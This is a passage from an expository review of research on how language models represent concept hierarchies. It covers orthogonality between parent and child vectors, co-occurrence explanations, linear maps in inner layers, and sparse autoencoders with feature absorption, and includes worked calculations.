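In the second baseline, which used shuffled vectors, the cosines stayed close to zero. The paper's appendix gives the same reason as the "blegg" example: as the critics argued, part (a) holds for any set of words inside a larger set when tokens are nearly at right angles to one another and concept vectors are averages.

The third baseline is the most important. Park and colleagues estimated each concept from its own random 70% of tokens, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero for the real vectors but became clearly negative for the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues note that a cosine of −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions, and it is about nine times the standard deviation of 0.022.

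*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* repeated the test on Gemma-2B and also found cosines near zero for true parents, while the shuffled baselines were shifted away from zero. It found a similar pattern in synthetic vectors built only from a model of how often words occur together.

The critics' longer post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, discusses the diagrams and the comparison of sibling concepts but not this control. It calls the results "a trivial consequence of the whitening transformation and the high dimensionality". If that were the whole explanation, the real and shuffled vectors should have behaved alike when the samples were separate.

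### What the separate samples detect

The size of the effect in shuffled vectors follows from the overlap between the samples. This calculation is not in the paper and uses averages instead of fitted vectors. It assumes the parent has N tokens at right angles to each other, each with squared length L². With complete sets of tokens, the parent's squared length and its dot product with the child are both L²/N. With separate 70% samples, the parent's average includes only 0.7N tokens, so its squared length rises to 1.43 L²/N. The dot product stays at L²/N because, on average, 70% of the child's sampled tokens are also in the parent's sample. The difference between child and parent therefore has a dot product of −0.43 L²/N with the parent.

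Dividing by the lengths gives a cosine of about −0.24 if the child has half as many tokens as the parent, and −0.10 if it has a tenth as many. The negative cosines in the shuffled control are thus an effect of sampling, and they are closer to zero when the child has far fewer tokens than the parent.

Real vectors can avoid this effect because the words share a component. Suppose a parent has 100 tokens, a tenth of each token's squared length comes from a component common to all of them, and the remaining parts are at right angles to one another. For a child with half the tokens, the cosine shrinks from −0.24 to −0.08. The child in this example could be any half of the parent's tokens, so a random half of the animal words would do as well as the mammals. The control is good evidence that animal words share a component, which the held-out words and the similar siblings also indicate. It is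 much weaker evidence that the division into mammals, birds and fish has a special geometry.

An average close to zero can also result simply from using averages as concept vectors. With these vectors, part (a) means that mammals project as far along the animal vector, on average, as animals do overall. If the children make up the whole parent without overlapping, the parent's vector is the average of the children's vectors, weighted by size. The dot products of the parent with each child's difference from it must then have a weighted average of zero, whatever the vectors are. For example, two equally large children at (3, 0) and (1, 0) have a parent at (2, 0). Their differences from the parent are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the dot products are 2 and −2, which average zero even though both differences lie along the same line as the parent.

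The result is therefore informative because of how close the individual concepts are to zero. WordNet's categories do not divide so neatly, and the failure without whitening shows that real words do not satisfy part (a) under every measure of angle. But in a whitened space with 2,048 dimensions, we would also expect a small spread if the features that distinguish mammals from other animals were unrelated to those that all animals share. Right angles would then be the default, and explaining them would not require a theory of hierarchy.

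## Where does the pattern come from, and what use is it for interpreting models?

The controls suggest that the vectors for animal words share a component. One possible reason is that animal words tend to appear near each other in text. Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart develop this explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*.

### From word counts to a hierarchy

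Nava and Wyart removed every word except WordNet nouns from English Wikipedia and counted how often two nouns fell within 16 places of each other. They gave closer pairs more weight. For each pair they then compared the count with chance:

M(i, j) = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1), where R is how often i and j occur together divided by how often they would by chance.

A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts has M = 0, and a pair that occurs together three times as often as that has M = 1. The maximum value of M is 2.

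Words that are closer in WordNet have higher scores. The average score falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of links between two words in a simplified version of the WordNet tree. The fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235d), so each extra link cuts the score by about 71%. The curve gives 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one link apart, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower".

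Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Nava and Wyart rely on an earlier result that the dot product of two word2vec vectors approximates M for that pair, so the table of scores approximately determines the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The eigenvectors of the table give the main directions in which the vectors spread out. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the spread lies in that direction.

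Nava and Wyart use a tree of seven words as an example. "Organism" is at the top, with "animal" and "plant" below it. "Bird" and "fish" are below "animal", and "flower" and "tree" are below "plant". Because the scores depend only on distance, swapping the two branches below any word leaves the table unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that each eigenvector can therefore either give the same number to all words on a level or give opposite numbers to the two branches below some word. They also prove that the leading splits separate the broadest branches first and finer ones later.

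For this tree, the four largest eigenvalues from the fitted curve are about 3.47, 2.71, 1.80 and 1.80 (this calculation is not in the paper). The eigenvector for 3.47 has the same sign for every word, so it doesn't separate any of them. The eigenvector for 2.71 separates animals from plants, and the two for 1.80 separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The eigenvalue for bird and fish is a word's score with itself minus the score between the two words, or 1.97 − 0.17. The eigenvalue for animals and plants is larger because each side has three words, and their scores with each other add to the total.

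To test the theory more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the predicted main directions with the real ones. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. They also matched better than a stricter control that shuffled the vectors only within each tree. Because this control keeps the same group of words together, a component shared by all animal words, for example, could not explain the result. The arrangement of words inside the group must also reflect the hierarchy.

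The match persisted when the researchers centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, but the right angles that Park and colleagues measured did not. However, the sample was narrow, because only 21 starting words had enough descendants for a 15-word tree and the researchers left out ambiguous words.

### How much co-occurrence explains

Co-occurrence also produces angles close to those of Theorem 8. In the seven-word tree, let the animal vector be the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". Its dot product with the bird vector is (0.57 + 1.97 + 0.17)/3, or about 0.90, and its squared length is about 0.95. If these two numbers were equal, the animal vector would be exactly orthogonal to the difference, bird minus animal. Because they differ slightly, the cosine is about −0.04, an angle of 92.5 degrees. The cosines in Nava and Wyart's full model are not exactly zero either,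 even without noise.

The theory also explains why siblings are similar, which Theorem 8 does not. "Bird" and "fish" have a higher dot product than "bird" and "flower" because they occur together more often.

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a concept vector should do. If word counts can produce nearly the same angles, finding them in a model is not evidence that the model has a mechanism built for hierarchy. The geometry is still real and may be useful.

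Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", but their evidence does not establish this. Their theory describes word2vec, and they acknowledge that extending it to the training of language models remains a challenge. A model that predicts the next token also has to learn which words occur together, so it is hard to separate an explanation based on co-occurrence from one based on function.

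### Parents and children in the inner layers

Unlike unembedding vectors, the vectors in a model's inner layers depend on context. When Nava and Wyart gave single words to Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the middle-layer vectors matched their predictions much less closely, but still better than for shuffled words.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how prompts about a word's category, typical situation or emotional associations move its vector from its position in a neutral prompt. The most common direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation, so no single vector describes what a context does to concepts. They report that different models arrange concepts in similar ways, and that word co-occurrence cannot fully explain the similarity. The experiments did not test hierarchies, but the results suggest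 that word co-occurrence may explain less about inner layers than about unembedding vectors.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies directly in the inner layers. They used four models and five domains, and included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they took the model's vector for "Osaka" and fitted a linear map from it to the vector for "Japan" in a later layer. They fitted a separate map for each level of each hierarchy.

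Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the child vectors. To predict a child's parent, the researchers chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's vector. They tested the maps on branches not used for fitting. For example, they fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

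They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. In the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the vector for "Paris" and added the direction for Germany. The intervention succeeded if "Germany" became more likely than "France". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with those for a simpler method that averages the vectors of each parent's children:

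| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy with averages | Intervention success | Intervention success with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Averaging token vectors worked fairly well for finding concept vectors at the last layer, but averaging works poorly at the inner layers. The scores in the table are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the examples that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

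The maps performed best with 150 to 250 dimensions, compared with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 in the models' vectors. Maps fitted on one domain often predicted parents in another, but interventions using them mostly failed there. Qwen3 14B showed a similar gap within a single domain. On a set of organisms that all four models had answered correctly, its accuracy was 0.80 but its intervention success was 0.12. A parent can therefore be easy to read from a vector even when the direction used to read it has little effect on the model's predictions.

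Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. They measured how much clouds of points differ in shape, and hierarchical domains differed from each other by 1.88 on average and from nouns in ordinary text by 4.87. But the noun vectors came directly from the model, while the hierarchy vectors came from the fitted maps, which could explain part of the gap.

These experiments test whether a linear method can recover a child's parent, but they do not test Theorem 8, because the researchers scaled every parent direction to length 1, which discards the lengths needed to subtract a parent from a child, and did not measure the angles that the theorem concerns. Also, nothing makes the levels consistent with each other. In one example, the maps for Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then classed it as a fish.

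### Sparse autoencoders and feature absorption

The most direct use Park and colleagues suggest for their geometry is in sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity accurately by combining only a few features from a large learned list, ideally with one understandable concept per feature.

Park and colleagues argue that a list with separate features for animal, mammal and bird is hard to learn because the three vectors overlap strongly. They propose using animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal instead. By Theorem 8, the two differences are at right angles to animal but not to each other. In the six-token example, the differences are exact opposites.

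Training may also work against this proposal. Suppose the model's activity for the word "dog" contains the mammal vector. An autoencoder can build that vector from two features, animal and mammal minus animal, or from a single mammal feature that already includes the animal part. The single feature has a smaller sparsity penalty. The animal feature then stays active for birds but not for mammals, which is an example of feature absorption.

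Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced this with artificial data in which a specific feature could occur only together with a general one. The autoencoder's unit for the general feature fired only when the specific feature was absent, and the unit for the specific feature pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The autoencoder perfectly recovered features that occurred independently. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. Anyone who monitored a model with the general feature's unit would miss the cases in which the specific feature's unit fires instead.

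Having too few features causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a single-unit autoencoder trained on the same kind of hierarchy. The unit learned the general feature with part of the specific one mixed in, and its cosine with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one.

Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one shared parent feature is better than several child features. Suppose that k children are active at once, each active feature adds a penalty of λ, and leaving out a child's own feature adds an error of α². The total is then kλ with separate features and λ + kα² with the shared feature. The shared feature gives the lower total when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With α² = 0.1, this threshold is 0.2 for two children and about 0.11 for ten. With one active child there is no threshold, because replacing one child feature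 with one parent feature doesn't reduce the number of active features. The formula is therefore of little use for mutually exclusive categories such as mammal and bird when a text is about only one of them.

### Autoencoders built around hierarchy

Park and Veitch, with Mark Muchane and Sean Richardson, built the hierarchy into the autoencoder in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder for more specific features. This autoencoder runs only when the general feature is active, and it adds at most one specific feature. The design follows the idea that a specific concept is the general concept plus one corner of a polytope.

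The team trained the design on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. With 64 specific features for each general one, it reconstructed the vectors about as well as a standard autoencoder that needed four times the computation. It also showed less absorption in a test of whether features track the first letter of a word. The team checked for duplicate features by comparing the eight strongest features for the same sentence in two languages and counting those that did not match. The count fell from 9.77 to 8.45 out of 16 for English and French, and by 14% to 20% across all six language pairs.

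These gains support a two-level structure, but they are not evidence for right angles between parents and children. The design does not require them, and it penalizes overlap only among the general features. The absorption test concerned spelling rather than meaning. Some learned families are also not hierarchies under Definition 2. For example, one "marriage" feature has "divorce" below it, and a divorce is not a kind of marriage. The team reports that some features remain hard to interpret and that reconstruction is far from perfect.

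In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) changed how the autoencoder chooses its features. Their version uses matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best matches the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. The remainder is always perpendicular to the feature just subtracted. This suits a representation in which the animal part comes first and the mammal part is perpendicular to it.

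The researchers compared matching pursuit with other autoencoders on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. Standard autoencoders absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka autoencoder, whose training encourages some features to be coarse and others fine, kept the levels apart but made siblings look more opposed than they were. Matching pursuit recovered the relationships between levels and between siblings when siblings overlapped little or moderately, but it broke down when they overlapped heavily. Most of the other experiments used vision models, and the researchers say they are not proposing a "superior" architecture.

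Their target, which they call conditional orthogonality, is for any two features from different levels to be at right angles. They describe it as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result, but the two agree only if the child feature is the difference between the child and parent vectors, such as mammal minus animal, rather than the full mammal vector.

A hierarchical design may also lead researchers to see parent-child relationships that do not exist. Researchers often treat one feature as the parent of another if the parent is active almost every time the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test gives false positives in several kinds of autoencoder, including Matryoshka and matching pursuit versions. In one case, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" appeared to have a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time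 feature was weakly active on those words. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, so it passed as the parent of almost any other feature. Both examples came from the paper's own design, in which a child can be active only when its parent is.

Cao and colleagues also require the parent's and the child's vectors to both point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe. Park and colleagues' theory predicts this for true pairs. In the six-token example, the animal vector and mammal minus animal both have a cosine of 0.71 with the mammal vector. By this stricter standard, the new design found many more valid pairs than earlier designs, and its results on other benchmarks were competitive.

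### Concepts without a set of tokens

The theory's reliance on sets of tokens is a particular problem for the concepts that matter most for safety, such as truthfulness, because whether a token is a true answer depends on the question. "Paris" is true if the question is about the capital of France, but false if it is about the capital of Italy. One could collect words such as "true" and "correct", but adding their concept vector would make the model more likely to produce those words, not to give true answers.

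An alternative is to define a concept by example texts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and work out when an autoencoder's features can pick it out. One feature of a standard autoencoder can do this only if a flat boundary separates the examples from everything else. Requiring several features to be active together can enclose a more complicated region, but this still fails if other inputs lie among the examples. Zhang and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem when separating a child concept from the rest of its parent. Lies, for instance, would have to be separable from other false statements. Their experiments used artificial data, images and restaurant-style review text sorted by star rating, so they don't show whether truthfulness meets these conditions.

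Another common approach is to build a direction from pairs of opposites. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, did this for 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, in the inner layers of two Llama models. If the directions had been at right angles, any three dimensions would have accounted for about 9% of their variation. The top three dimensions accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Steering a word along one scale also changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the directions. For example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful would also make the model more likely to call it soft.

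Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that models could be easier to audit and control if scales such as true to false, good to bad and safe to dangerous share a few dimensions. The same overlap would make it harder to change one scale without affecting the others. A scale built from words like "true" and "false" measures how strongly the model associates a word with truth, not whether the model's own statements are true.
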